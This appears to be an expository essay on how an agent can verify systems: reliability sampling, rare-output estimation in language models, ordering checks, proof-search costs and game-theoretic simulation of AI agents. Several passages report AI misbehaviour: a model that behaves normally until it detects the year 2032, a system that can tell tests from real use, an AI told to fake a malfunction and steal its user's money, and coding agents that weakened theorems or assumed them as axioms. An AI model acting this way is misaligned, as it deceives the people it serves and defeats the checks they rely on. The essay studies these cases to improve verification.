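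Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also argue that engineers may be able to build software this dependable but more often lack a way to demonstrate that they have. A clean record supports little on its own. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, and then sees n clean trials, should put the chance of another n clean trials at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is barely more than half when n is large. On that basis, a system that has run for ten years without failing has about an even chance of running for another ten. To justify a much stronger claim, the agent needs some other reason to trust the system, such as a proof or a long record of similar systems.

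In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that the pessimism can go too far. He shows that quantifying software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though he doubts it is practical in all of them, and warns that developers who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the earlier results, since the 3/q rule is usable for a system that is allowed to fail once in 10,000 demands, where 30,000 realistic trials may be feasible.

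### Finding the next bug

Testers often want to find and fix faults as well as estimate how frequent they are. One way to find faults is fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk studied two widely used fuzzers, AFL and libFuzzer. They found that a tester with twice as many machines can find the same known bugs in half the time, but that the number of machines needed to find more bugs in the same time grows exponentially with the number of additional bugs. Each additional bug found in 24 hours might require doubling the number of machines.

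Finding bugs by running a program on random inputs is like collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get and each new one takes longer. Suppose a program has bugs that random inputs trigger once in 1,000 runs, once in 2,000, once in 4,000 and so on. Ten thousand runs will probably find the first three or four. Each bug after that needs about twice as many runs as the one before, so finding ten more takes about 1,000 times as many.

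A fuzzer that learns from earlier inputs may find some bugs sooner, but an agent should still treat a long list of fixed bugs mainly as evidence that the remaining ones are hard to trigger at random, not that few remain. Someone who can read the code and construct an input may trigger them easily.

### Inputs unlike the samples

All the figures so far hold only if the system meets the same mix of inputs in use as in testing. If no input is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use can be at most k times the rate in testing. After 300,000 trials without a failure, an agent can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 on the test mix, but if k is 100, it can claim only a rate below 1 in 1,000 in use. If the system will meet inputs that the test mix never contained, k has no limit and the trials put no bound on the failure rate in use.

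Time is an easy thing to leave out of a sample. Any number of 100-day tests would have missed the Boeing 787 counter that overflowed after 248 days. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives a more worrying example, an AI model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An adversary who chooses the inputs creates the same difficulty, because an input that the test mix would produce once in a billion trials may be the only one the adversary sends. (A system that can tell a test from real use is harder still to sample, even when the inputs look the same.)

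The agent can improve the sample by over-representing inputs it considers dangerous, but it has to think of them first. For example, testing the faulty `store` program described at the start on one negative input is more useful than testing it on a billion positive ones.

### Estimating rare failures from a model's internals

An agent with access to a system's code or weights may be able to estimate a failure rate without waiting for failures. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small transformers with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely next one, given inputs drawn from a precisely described distribution. They focused on tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5, and found the true values by running each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion.

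One family of methods, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that cause the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. If a trigger word appears in one input in a million, the tester can put it in one input in ten and count each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure. The other family, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal states and calculates how much of it lies in the region that produces the output. Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than activation extrapolation, and that both did better than ordinary sampling.

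That ranking depends on how the errors are scored. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that importance sampling often finds no trigger for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of exactly zero, which makes the score used in the original comparison infinite. Wu and Hilton had dealt with this by adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which an agent that needs an estimate would not have.

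Parulekar and Liu propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. They also propose an estimator that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies and varies them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states survive each of nine rounds, the estimate is 10^−9, even though no round depends on an event rarer than one in ten.

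When both kinds of error counted about equally, this estimator beat the best extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation method did better because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. An agent that loses 90 from a wrong pass and 10 from a wrong refusal might prefer overestimates, provided they don't make it turn away most good systems. Neither method offers a guarantee. The new estimator samples from a fitted distribution of internal states, and it sometimes badly underestimated the risk where the fit was poor in the tails.

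The Alignment Research Center, the organisation behind Wu and Hilton's work, wants to avoid sampling from the model where possible. Its *Competing with sampling* illustrates why with a catastrophe that occurs only if three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10^−18. Estimating that probability directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results would take only about 3 million.

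The estimate in this example depends on the three conditions being independent, as it did for the programs that vote. If some shared cause produces all three once in a billion inputs, the true probability is a billion times the estimate, and 3 million samples would almost certainly miss it. The organisation says that knowledge of independence should come from the structure of the network rather than from the samples. It has in mind an algorithm that would calculate the estimate from a formal explanation, which might be as large as the network and just as hard for a person to follow.

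Estimating a network's average output more efficiently than by sampling has so far worked for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of layers, with random weights and random bell-curve inputs. For example, if a single neuron's input follows the standard bell curve, a formula gives the average output of ReLU as 0.399 and the chance that the input exceeds 5 as about 1 in 3.5 million. Sampling would need about 340,000 draws to estimate the average to within 0.001, and many millions to see an input above 5 even a few times.

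A full network is harder because each layer distorts the bell curve and makes the neurons depend on one another. The researchers therefore pass a summary of the distribution from layer to layer, containing averages, variances, correlations and sometimes higher-order terms, called cumulants, that record departures from a bell curve. They prove that for a network of fixed depth and large width n, their best method reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, provided the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, though the experiments mostly used ReLU. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as sampling.

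The advantage was larger for rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities near 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same computation, ordinary sampling estimates the probabilities of such rare events less accurately than guessing zero.

The results are weaker outside these conditions. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer than sampling in wall-clock time, because nobody has optimised them for real hardware. Training is a larger obstacle, since it can make the very terms that the method leaves out important. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained models, the Alignment Research Center says it would consider matching random sampling on a 432-parameter model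 a major research breakthrough.

Wu and colleagues conjecture that a calculation from the weights can always match sampling, given the record of how training selected those weights. *Competing with sampling* suggests that finding the necessary explanation might take about as much computation as training the network. If so, the method would suit a developer much better than an outside agent, which may have neither the training record nor comparable computing power. The proposal also doesn't require the algorithm to verify the explanation it receives, so an agent that gets one from an untrusted developer would need its own reason to believe it.

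### When a proof is the better buy

For a fixed level of confidence, sampling costs about 3c/q, where c is the cost of one trial and q is the tolerated failure rate, so the cost rises tenfold whenever q falls by a factor of ten. The cost of proving that the system never fails doesn't depend on q. In the delegation example, a complete proof that costs 3 leaves the agent with a net gain of 1.5, which is more than sampling can offer if a bad program fails less than about 0.7% of the time. A proof that costs 1 is better than sampling if the failure rate is below about 4%. Below 0.22%, ordinary trials are worth nothing to this agent, and any proof that costs less than 4.5 is worth having.

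As a rough cost comparison, the two seL4 proofs took 11 person-years, or about $1.5 million at the team's rate. If an hour of testing costs one cent, the same sum buys 150 million hours and supports a claim of at most one failure in 50 million hours. Testing enough to support a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours would cost $30 million. Testing is cheaper for looser requirements, but the point where proof becomes cheaper depends on the price of an hour of testing, which for a real aircraft is far more than a cent.

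A proof covers every input but only within its model, while a trial covers one input on the actual machine, including the processor and the timing that the seL4 proof leaves out. An agent that has a proof but is only 98% sure that the proof's model is correct still faces an expected loss of 1.8. At 0.01 per trial, it should also test the real system if a wrong model would show up in more than about one trial in 180.

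## Choosing which properties to check first, and when to stop

An agent usually has several properties to check and may not have the resources to check them all. Even if it does, the order affects the total effort, because one failure may make the remaining checks pointless. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews two decades of research on choosing the order, a problem that also comes up in medical diagnosis and database queries.

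### When the system must pass every check

Suppose an agent will use a program only if it passes every check, so it stops at the first failure. Let c be the cost of a check and q the probability that it fails, and assume that failures are independent. If checks i and j are next to each other in the order, running i first costs cᵢ + (1 − qᵢ)cⱼ on average, because the agent pays for j only if i passes. Running j first costs cⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)cᵢ. The first total is lower if

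cᵢ/qᵢ < cⱼ/qⱼ

Swapping two neighbouring checks, i and j, doesn't affect what the agent spends on the others, because it has already run the earlier ones and reaches the later ones only if both i and j pass. Any order that isn't sorted by increasing cost divided by probability of failure contains two neighbours that the agent would do better to swap, so the best plan is to sort the checks this way. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) credits Mitten (1960), Boothroyd (1960) and Kadane (1969) with finding this rule independently.

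| Check | Cost | Probability of failure | Cost ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.3 | 10 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.01 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 0.02 | 50 |

The order A, B, C costs 3 + 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.99 × 1 = 3.83 on average. Running the checks from lowest to highest cost gives the order B, C, A, which costs 0.2 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.98 × 3 = 4.10. Check A costs fifteen times as much as B but is thirty times as likely to end the series. The order A, C, B costs only 0.004 more than the best one, so the agent doesn't need precise estimates of the two small probabilities.

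The agent can use the same ratio to decide when to stop. With the payoffs from the delegation example, an agent that would otherwise delegate avoids a loss of 90 whenever a check exposes a fault. The check is therefore worth 90q, and the agent should run it only if c/q is below 90, as it is for all three checks. If the loss were 40, the agent should run A and B and then delegate without running C.

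The agent can't use this test to decide whether to start checking, because it is only 68% confident that all three properties hold and would refuse if it checked nothing. It has to value the whole series of checks, which is worth 6.79 before costs and 2.96 after them.

Sometimes one check depends on another. Suppose the agent builds a model of the program while running C, and A needs that model. The agent can treat C followed by A as a single check that costs 1 + 0.98 × 3 = 3.94 and fails with probability 0.314. Its ratio is about 12.5, so the pair goes before B. Fast methods exist when the ordering constraints can be built up by placing groups of checks one after another or side by side. With arbitrary constraints, a closely related scheduling problem has no known fast solution.

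Redundancy can change which check goes first. If the program needs only two of the three properties, the agent should start with B. Ünlüyurt describes a general rule for a system that needs k of n properties. The agent should choose a check that is among the first n − k + 1 when sorted by cost over probability of failure, because that many failures rule the system out, and among the first k when sorted by cost over probability of success, because that many passes are enough. (The review prints the two numbers the other way round, which would contradict its own rule for systems that need every property.)

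Checks that detect the same faults are harder to order. Suppose a fourth check, D, costs 3 and fails a quarter of the time, but only on programs that A also rejects. Its ratio of 12 would put it second, but a program that has passed A cannot fail D, so the agent should skip D. The agent can often avoid redundant checks like this by recalculating the failure probabilities after every pass. Finding the best order is NP-complete when the checks can depend on each other in any way, but Ünlüyurt reports a method whose average cost is at most four times the minimum.

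If waiting for results is costly, the agent may want to run some checks at the same time. Running all three together costs 4.2. If each round of waiting costs between about 0.01 and 0.51, the best plan is to run A alone and then B and C together.

The ratio rule also helps an agent find a fault it already knows exists. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) considers a failed system with exactly one faulty component. An agent minimizes the average cost of finding that component by testing components in increasing order of test cost divided by the probability that the component is faulty.

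### When one of several systems will do

An agent choosing among systems can stop when it finds one that is good enough. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) models this as a search through closed boxes. Each box holds a prize of unknown value X, independent of the others, and opening it costs c. The searcher can open boxes in any order, stop at any time, and keep the best prize found so far.

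The solution gives each box an index z, which satisfies

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting shortfalls as zero. A searcher who already had a prize worth exactly z would therefore be indifferent between opening the box and stopping. The best policy is to open the unopened box with the highest index each time, and to stop when the best prize found is worth more than the index of every box left.

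If a system is worth R with probability p and nothing otherwise, and inspecting it costs c, its index is R − c/p. Suppose each inspection costs 1. System A is worth 20 with probability 0.1, so its index is 10. System B is worth 10 with probability 0.5, so its index is 8. The agent should inspect A first, although inspecting only A yields 1 on average and inspecting only B yields 4. Starting with A yields 4.6 on average, and starting with B yields 4.5.

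The agent checks the long shot first because success would end the search. If it fails, the agent can still turn to the safer system. Weitzman points out that the index doesn't depend on how a box's value is distributed below z, since a low prize doesn't end the search, however low it is.

*Pandora's Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2019) describes a convenient way to calculate this policy's payoff. The payoff equals the average of the highest value after each system's value is capped at its index. In the example, the highest capped value is 10 with probability 0.1 and 8 with probability 0.9 × 0.5, so the average is again 4.6.

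If all the systems would be worth the same amount if successful, the policy inspects them in increasing order of cost divided by probability of success. Weitzman notes that finding the least-cost order for a set of checks that a system must all pass also has essentially the structure of a special case of his model. The policy may no longer be optimal if one inspection gives information about another system or if the agent can abandon an inspection halfway, both of which are common with proofs.

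### Using a system without inspecting it

Weitzman's searcher must open a box before taking its prize, while an agent can often delegate to a system it has never checked. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, studies what this option changes. Each box now needs a second number, the backup value b, which satisfies

c = E[max(b − X, 0)]

With one box and a fallback option, the agent should take the box unopened if the fallback is worth less than b, open it if the fallback is worth between b and z, and keep the fallback if it is worth more than z. In the delegation example at 95% confidence, a perfect check that costs 4.5 gives b = 0, which equals the value of refusing, so 4.5 is again the most a perfect check can cost and still be worth making.

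With several boxes, the option to take one without inspecting it can reverse the order of inspection. In Doval's example, a student is choosing between two schools, and visiting either costs 0.25. School A is worth 1, 2 or 5 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and has an index of 4. School B is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability, and has an index of 2.5. The student should visit A first if she must visit a school before enrolling in it, but B first if she can enroll without visiting.

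When visits are optional, the student should visit B first. If B is worth 0, the student enrols at A without visiting it, and if B is worth 3, visiting A is worthwhile. This plan yields 2.625 on average, compared with about 2.56 for visiting A first and 2.5 for enrolling at A straight away. With a third school, the best order for visiting A and B can depend on what the student learns at the third, so no fixed ranking is always right.

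An agent can still use one test to rule out stopping. While several boxes remain, it should not take one unopened if another box's index is higher than the first box's average value. Passing this test doesn't prove that stopping is right, since school A passes it in the example.

*Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (Fu, Li and Liu, 2022) proves that finding the best policy is NP-hard, even if every box can hold only three different values. It also shows that at least one best policy has a simple form. The agent decides in advance which one box it might take unopened, and opens certain others in a set order. As soon as one of them yields a high enough prize, the agent gives up the option of taking a box unopened and follows the index rule for the remaining boxes.

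Finding that set order is hard. Fu and colleagues give a method that comes as close to the best payoff as the user wants, but getting closer takes more computation. A much simpler approach is to either follow the index rule or take the box with the highest average value without opening it, whichever yields more. This guarantees at least half the best payoff, and in the school example it achieves about 98%.

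### Proving as a series of purchases

Verifying a program requires proving every proof obligation, which is one of the separate statements that make up the claim. One lemma may help to prove several obligations. For this situation, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) built CoCo-Prover, described in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*. It works in the proof assistant Lean and treats each step of a proof attempt as the purchase of a computation.

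The formal objective scores a run 1 if it proves everything and 0 otherwise, minus λ times the money spent. The value of a computation is the expected value of the position it leads to, minus λ times its cost. Stopping has a value of 0. If λ is 0.05 per dollar, a finished proof is worth $20. An agent with a 40% chance of finishing should then continue only if it expects to spend less than $8.

The objective also shows when a cheap attempt isn't worth making. Suppose the agent is sure to finish eventually, and a failed attempt leaves it where it started. Then an attempt is worth making only if it costs no more than its chance of success times the expected cost of the remaining work. If that work is expected to cost $2, a ten-cent attempt needs at least a 5% chance of success.

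CoCo-Prover relies on a language model, called the router, rather than calculating any of these values. The router reads the open goals and the record of earlier attempts, then chooses a group of goals, a tool and a level of effort. Of the four tools, one runs Lean's automated tactics without calling a model, one writes proofs, one proposes helper lemmas, and one diagnoses failed attempts and decides how far to backtrack. The router starts with a written instruction to choose the action with the lowest total expected cost among those equally likely to leave everything provable, and it revises its instructions as results come in.

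Yao and colleagues prove that a router beats a fixed routine exactly when the value it saves through better choices exceeds the extra cost of making them. The theorem doesn't show that a language model acting as the router meets this condition.

In practice, the objective also has little effect on when CoCo-Prover stops. The researchers assume a very small λ, so success comes first and cost only breaks ties. CoCo-Prover continues until it succeeds, runs out of permitted actions or reaches an outside limit, which was $30 per problem in the main tests on single functions. An agent with a limited budget would need to set λ according to what the proof is worth to it.

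A proof graph records which goals remain open in each lemma and which lemmas depend on others. The router can use it to find savings it would miss by considering each goal alone. In one of the paper's examples, two goals would each take 5 units of effort to prove directly, while a helper lemma takes 6 and leaves nothing more to prove for either goal. Proving the lemma takes more effort than proving one goal directly, but it saves 4 units across both. If a helper lemma turns out to be false, the graph also shows which work depended on it, so the prover can keep the rest.

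Under the ratio rule, a prover can also save effort by starting with its hardest obligations. Suppose nine obligations take 1 unit of effort each and have a 1% chance of failing, while a tenth takes 10 units and has a 50% chance. Starting with the hard one takes 14.3 units on average, compared with 17.8 for leaving it until last. Both orders succeed equally often, so starting with the hard obligation is better under the formal objective, but the router has to recognise that obligation from the text of the goals.

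Yao and colleagues tested CoCo-Prover with three language models on five benchmarks. CLEVER, VERINA and AlgoVeri contain single functions, NTP4VC contains statements generated from existing code, and Vero contains tasks that span a whole repository. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6-Terra. The best competing system was Humanize, an open-source prover, on the first three benchmarks, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex on NTP4VC and Vero, where Humanize was not tested.

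| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by CoCo-Prover | Solved by best rival | CoCo-Prover's cost on problems both solved | Rival's cost on the same problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 161 | 100% | 97.5% | $94.40 | $136.60 |
| VERINA | 189 | 100% | 98.9% | $244.50 | $299.50 |
| AlgoVeri | 77 | 89.6% | 85.7% | $66.60 | $67.40 |
| NTP4VC | 300 | 89.3% | 85.3% | $162.20 | $186.50 |
| Vero | 43 | 53.5% | 2.3% | $3.60 | $1.60 |

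The costs for Vero come from the only problem that both systems solved, so they are weak evidence of which is cheaper. The large difference on Vero is in how many problems each system solved. On single functions, CoCo-Prover's main benefit was lower cost, and the savings varied widely. Cost also depended on the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CoCo-Prover solved all 189 VERINA problems for about $80, a third of what it spent with GPT-5.6-Terra. These figures leave out unsolved problems, so an agent that budgeted from them would set aside too little.

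The researchers also removed one component at a time and reran the system on 30 problems with Gemini-3.5-Flash.

| Version | Total cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | $110.94 | 30 |
| Fixed order of tools instead of the router | $155.20 | 29 |
| No automated tactics | $117.39 | 29 |
| No helper lemmas | $157.06 | 27 |

The router and the helper lemmas account for most of the savings. Automated tactics raised the cost on AlgoVeri, where they tended to break goals into useless pieces. With only 30 problems, a difference of one or two solved could easily be due to chance. The experiment supports the claim that using the router costs less than following a fixed routine, but it doesn't show how close the router's choices are to the best possible ones.

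### Looking for a counterexample first

An agent that tries to prove a false statement can use its whole budget without learning that the statement is false. A counterexample proves the statement false and often shows what to repair.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a statement is false, and a proof attempt takes 100 units of effort. A search for counterexamples takes 5 units and finds one for 80% of false statements. Searching first takes 5 + 0.76 × 100 = 81 units on average, compared with 100 for attempting the proof immediately. The search is worthwhile if it takes less than 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 units. If it finds nothing, the chance that the statement is false falls to about 8%.

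In *From Token Bills to Benchmark Weeks*, Zheng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) propose this order for AI agents that design databases. Their planned system would first use model checking and automated solvers to look for a violation within a fixed bound. If it found none, it would then ask a language model for a proof. In their preliminary experiments, proving used substantially more tokens than coding, which strengthens the case for searching first. They have not measured how much the search would save.

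CoCo-Prover uses the same idea inside a proof. It tests proposed helper lemmas on random inputs before trying to prove them. When a proof attempt fails, it may look for a counterexample to the goal.

Searching for counterexamples is less useful if somebody has already removed most of the false statements. For CLEVER and AlgoVeri, Yao and colleagues checked by hand that each program met its specification before any prover ran. An agent has more reason to search when the code is unreviewed, unless counterexamples are likely to be very rare, as with the program that would misbehave only if Goldbach's conjecture were false.

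### When easy properties crowd out important ones

The ratio rule assumes that the agent will check every property unless one fails. If the agent runs out of money first, the rule can lead it to spend everything on trivial properties. In this example, each fault causes a separate loss, which the agent can avoid entirely if it finds the fault:

| Property | Cost of check | Probability of a fault | Loss from a fault | Expected loss avoided | Loss avoided per unit of cost |
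|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log messages are tidy | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| Halts on every input | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Never writes outside its memory | 3 | 0.1 | 90 | 9 | 3 |

Cost divided by probability of failure is 0.5 for tidy messages, 10 for halting and 30 for memory safety. An agent with a budget of 3 that started with the lowest ratio would check tidy messages and halting, then have too little left to check memory safety. It would avoid an expected loss of 0.54, whereas checking memory safety alone would avoid 9. With a limited budget, the agent should rank checks by expected loss avoided per unit of cost. It should skip the check for tidy messages whatever the budget, because that check costs more than the expected loss it avoids.

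Counting finished checks leads to the same mistake. Yao and colleagues treat every accepted proof as equally valuable, which is reasonable for comparing provers on a benchmark. But an agent that chose its own properties would score highest by this standard if it chose easy ones. Yao and colleagues also found that coding agents sometimes appeared to solve a hard problem by weakening the theorem or assuming it as an axiom, so they compared costs only on problems that both systems had validly solved.

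Zheng and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they gave an automated research system $50 to build a fast key-value store, a simple kind of database. The store was fast but lost some updates, because the system had exploited gaps in the written description of consistency. A throughput graph would not have revealed the fault. In another experiment, the same system produced a fast design with a concurrency bug that people found only by inspecting the code.

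An agent can detect this bias by asking what share of the expected loss its checks cover. In the example, the agent that follows the ratio rule has checked two of the three properties but covered only 6% of the expected loss. An agent can also plant a fault that it cares about, such as making a database drop one update in a thousand, and see whether any of its checks fail. If they all pass, more checks of the same kind won't help.

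The estimates of loss can have the same bias if the agent considers only properties that somebody has already specified. Memory safety, for example, would have been missing from the table if nobody had specified it. The agent should therefore list the ways it could lose before it looks at how much work each check would take, and it should count writing any missing specification as part of that work.

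## Checking a system that adapts to being checked

So far, we have assumed that the chance that a program lacks a property doesn't depend on whether anybody checks. That is reasonable if faults are accidents, but a designer who can profit from a fault will consider how likely the agent is to look for it. An agent that never checks will therefore meet more bad programs than one that often does. The agent's 95% confidence then depends partly on how often it checks, so to find out what a check is worth, it has to work out its own choices and the designer's together.

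### Paying to look before trusting

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) starts with an example. Alice has $100,000 in a bank account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant that would use the money to earn $50,000, which she and Bobble would split. But Bobble may have instructed the AI to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. Bobble has shared enough source code that Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox and learn what it will do.

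The table gives the results in thousands of dollars, with Alice's gain first and Bobble's second.

| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it without looking | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice simulates it, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate the AI, Bobble gains by defecting whenever she trusts it, so she walks out and both get nothing.

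The AI may still defect even if Alice has the option to simulate it. If she always simulated, the AI would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by not simulating. But if she never simulated, the AI would defect. The two sides can settle only on a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the cooperative equilibrium here, both sides randomize their choices.

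Let d be the probability that the AI defects and s the probability that Alice simulates it. The rest of the time she trusts it blindly. She is willing to vary her choice only if both options pay the same on average:

25(1 − d) − 100d = 25(1 − d) − 7

This gives 100d = 7, so the AI defects 7% of the time. Bobble is willing to vary its choice only if cooperating, which always earns 25, pays the same as defecting, which earns 150 when Alice doesn't look:

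25 = 150(1 − s)

So Alice simulates 5/6 of the time. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. She still loses her savings in about one deal out of 86, when the AI defects and she hasn't simulated it.

The earlier formula for a perfect check, min(pG, (1 − p)L), gives the same answer. With p = 0.93, a gain of 25 and a loss of 100, the check is worth exactly 7, which is what it costs. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every game of this kind, if the checker simulates sometimes but not always, the value of information equals the cost of simulating. If the value were higher, she would always simulate, and if it were lower, she never would.

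### What changes when checking gets cheaper

If the programmer's fee falls from $7,000 to $1,000, in equilibrium Alice simulates exactly as often as before, but the AI defects less.

| Cost of simulating | Alice simulates | AI defects | Alice's average gain | Bobble's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 1% | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 83% | 7% | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 83% | 15% | 6.25 | 25 |
| Above 20 | Never (she walks out) | Usually | 0 | 0 |

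Each side has to act so that the other is indifferent between its options. Alice has to simulate Bobble 5/6 of the time whatever the fee, because Bobble doesn't pay it. When the fee falls, Bobble has to defect less often, because otherwise Alice, who pays the fee, would simulate every time.

In general, as the price of simulating rises from zero, it passes a finite number of breakpoints where behaviour can change abruptly. Between two breakpoints, the checker's strategy can stay the same while the other side's strategy changes linearly with the price. The trust game has a breakpoint at 20, because above that price Alice can't expect to profit from dealing with Bobble. A subsidy that cuts the price of a check from 25 to 15 could therefore make her start checking, while a further cut to 1 would only make Bobble more honest.

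The rate of checking rises with the gain from cheating. If a theft earned Bobble 300 instead of 150, Alice would have to simulate 11/12 of the time, and the AI would still defect 7% of the time.

In the delegation example, a bad program costs the agent 90. If a check cost 4.5, the designer would supply bad programs 5% of the time, which could be where the agent's 95% confidence came from. If so, the 95% figure holds only at that checking cost. If a check cost 1, the share of bad programs would fall to about 1.1%.

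This reasoning assumes that Bobble knows the fee has dropped. Until it finds out, it keeps defecting 7% of the time, and a simulation worth 7 costs only 1. Alice should then simulate every time, so lowering the fee may well lead to more checking for a while.

An agent in Alice's position also can't judge a check by how often it finds something. At a fee of 1, 99 out of 100 simulations show an AI that would have cooperated anyway, and each simulation is worth only its fee. But if Alice stopped simulating, the AI would always defect and she would lose the entire 23.75.

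### When the ability to check helps and when it harms

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players if a lack of trust is the only thing that stops them from cooperating. They compare the original game with a version in which the player being checked must openly choose one action before the checker responds. If every equilibrium of that version is better for both players than every equilibrium of the original, the original is a generalised trust game. If a technical condition on ties also holds, and simulating reduces the checker's payoff by a small enough amount, any such game has an equilibrium in which the checker sometimes simulates and both players do better than they could without simulation.

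The theorem doesn't guarantee the players will reach this equilibrium. If Alice is sure the AI will defect, she has nothing to learn from simulating it, so she walks out. If she is going to walk out anyway, Bobble loses nothing by having the AI defect. With a fee of 7, this outcome is stable as long as the AI would defect at least 72% of the time.

If somebody paid Alice to simulate, she would always do it and the standoff would end. In a follow-up paper, *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024), Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because Alice would be tempted to simulate carelessly and keep part of the subsidy.

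In other games, the ability to simulate hurts at least one player. If one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can never help the simulated player. For example, suppose two players each pick a number, and the checker wins if the numbers match. If she can simulate her opponent for free, she wins every round.

The checker can also hurt herself. In this game from the 2023 paper, she chooses a row, the other player chooses a column, and her payoff comes first:

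| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the column player chooses Left, which is better for him whichever row the row player picks. She replies with Down and gets 2. If she is going to simulate him, he does better with Right, because her best reply is then Up, which gives him 2 and her 1. Making simulation free adds this equilibrium, which is worse for her, even though she can choose not to simulate. Subsidizing simulation removes the better equilibrium.

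When cooperation depends on a secret, both players can lose if one is able to simulate the other. Suppose two partners can each earn 100 from a business, and one of them will protect his share with a four-letter password. His partner has almost no chance of guessing it, and a wrong guess would send her to prison. But if she can simulate how he chooses the password, she can take his money and end up with 200. He foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100. The partnership is safe only if simulating him costs at least 100, the extra money she would get by stealing his share.

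Kovařík and colleagues also construct a game in which both players profit only if simulation has an intermediate cost. The deal is unfair to the simulated player if simulation is free and unfair to the checker if it costs too much, and either player can refuse to take part. No known method can quickly tell, for every game, whether simulation would help. For typical games where simulation costs little, though, the time needed to find all the equilibria grows only in proportion to the size of the game.

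### Learning only the probabilities

In the trust game, the simulation shows Alice exactly what the AI will do. But if the AI has a source of randomness that she can't predict, she might learn only that it cooperates with some probability r. The 2024 paper shows that this apparently small change can make checking useless.

Its version of the game has slightly different numbers. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose robot acts for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each gain 20. If it defects, Alice loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Analysing the robot costs Alice 2 and reveals r.

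By the time Alice knows r, she has already spent the 2 and can't get it back. She therefore trusts the robot as long as this is no worse than walking out:

20r − 100(1 − r) ≥ 0, so r ≥ 100/120, or 83.3%

Bob has no reason to build a robot that cooperates more than 83.3% of the time. Alice would trust the 83.3% robot after checking it, so a more cooperative one would earn him less whether she checks or trusts blindly. At 83.3%, trusting the robot is worth exactly 0 to Alice, so the checking fee leaves her 2 worse off than walking out. She would recover the fee if the robot cooperated 85% of the time, but Bob would gain by lowering the rate once she had paid.

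Alice therefore never checks. Bob's best robot against someone who never checks is one that always defects, so Alice walks out, as she would if she couldn't check. Lowering the price doesn't help, because she loses by checking at any price above zero. Kovařík and colleagues extend the result to a large class of games in which the simulated player sees the checker's move before acting. Whatever the checker does, the simulated player can leave her with no more than she could have secured on her own.

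Checking becomes useful again if Alice has a good alternative to trusting the robot fully. Suppose she can trust it partially by registering her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. If the robot cooperates, she and Bob then gain 10 each, half as much as under full trust. If it defects, it can take only 25 from her instead of 100. The robot can't tell which level of trust she has chosen.

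To earn full trust, the robot now has to make it at least as good for her as partial trust:

20r − 100(1 − r) ≥ 10r − 25(1 − r), so r ≥ 75/85, or 88.2%

Bob wants to meet this standard because a robot that just meets it earns him 29.4 under full trust but only 11.8 under partial trust. Alice then gains 5.9 on average before her fee, so the analysis is worthwhile if the fee is less than that.

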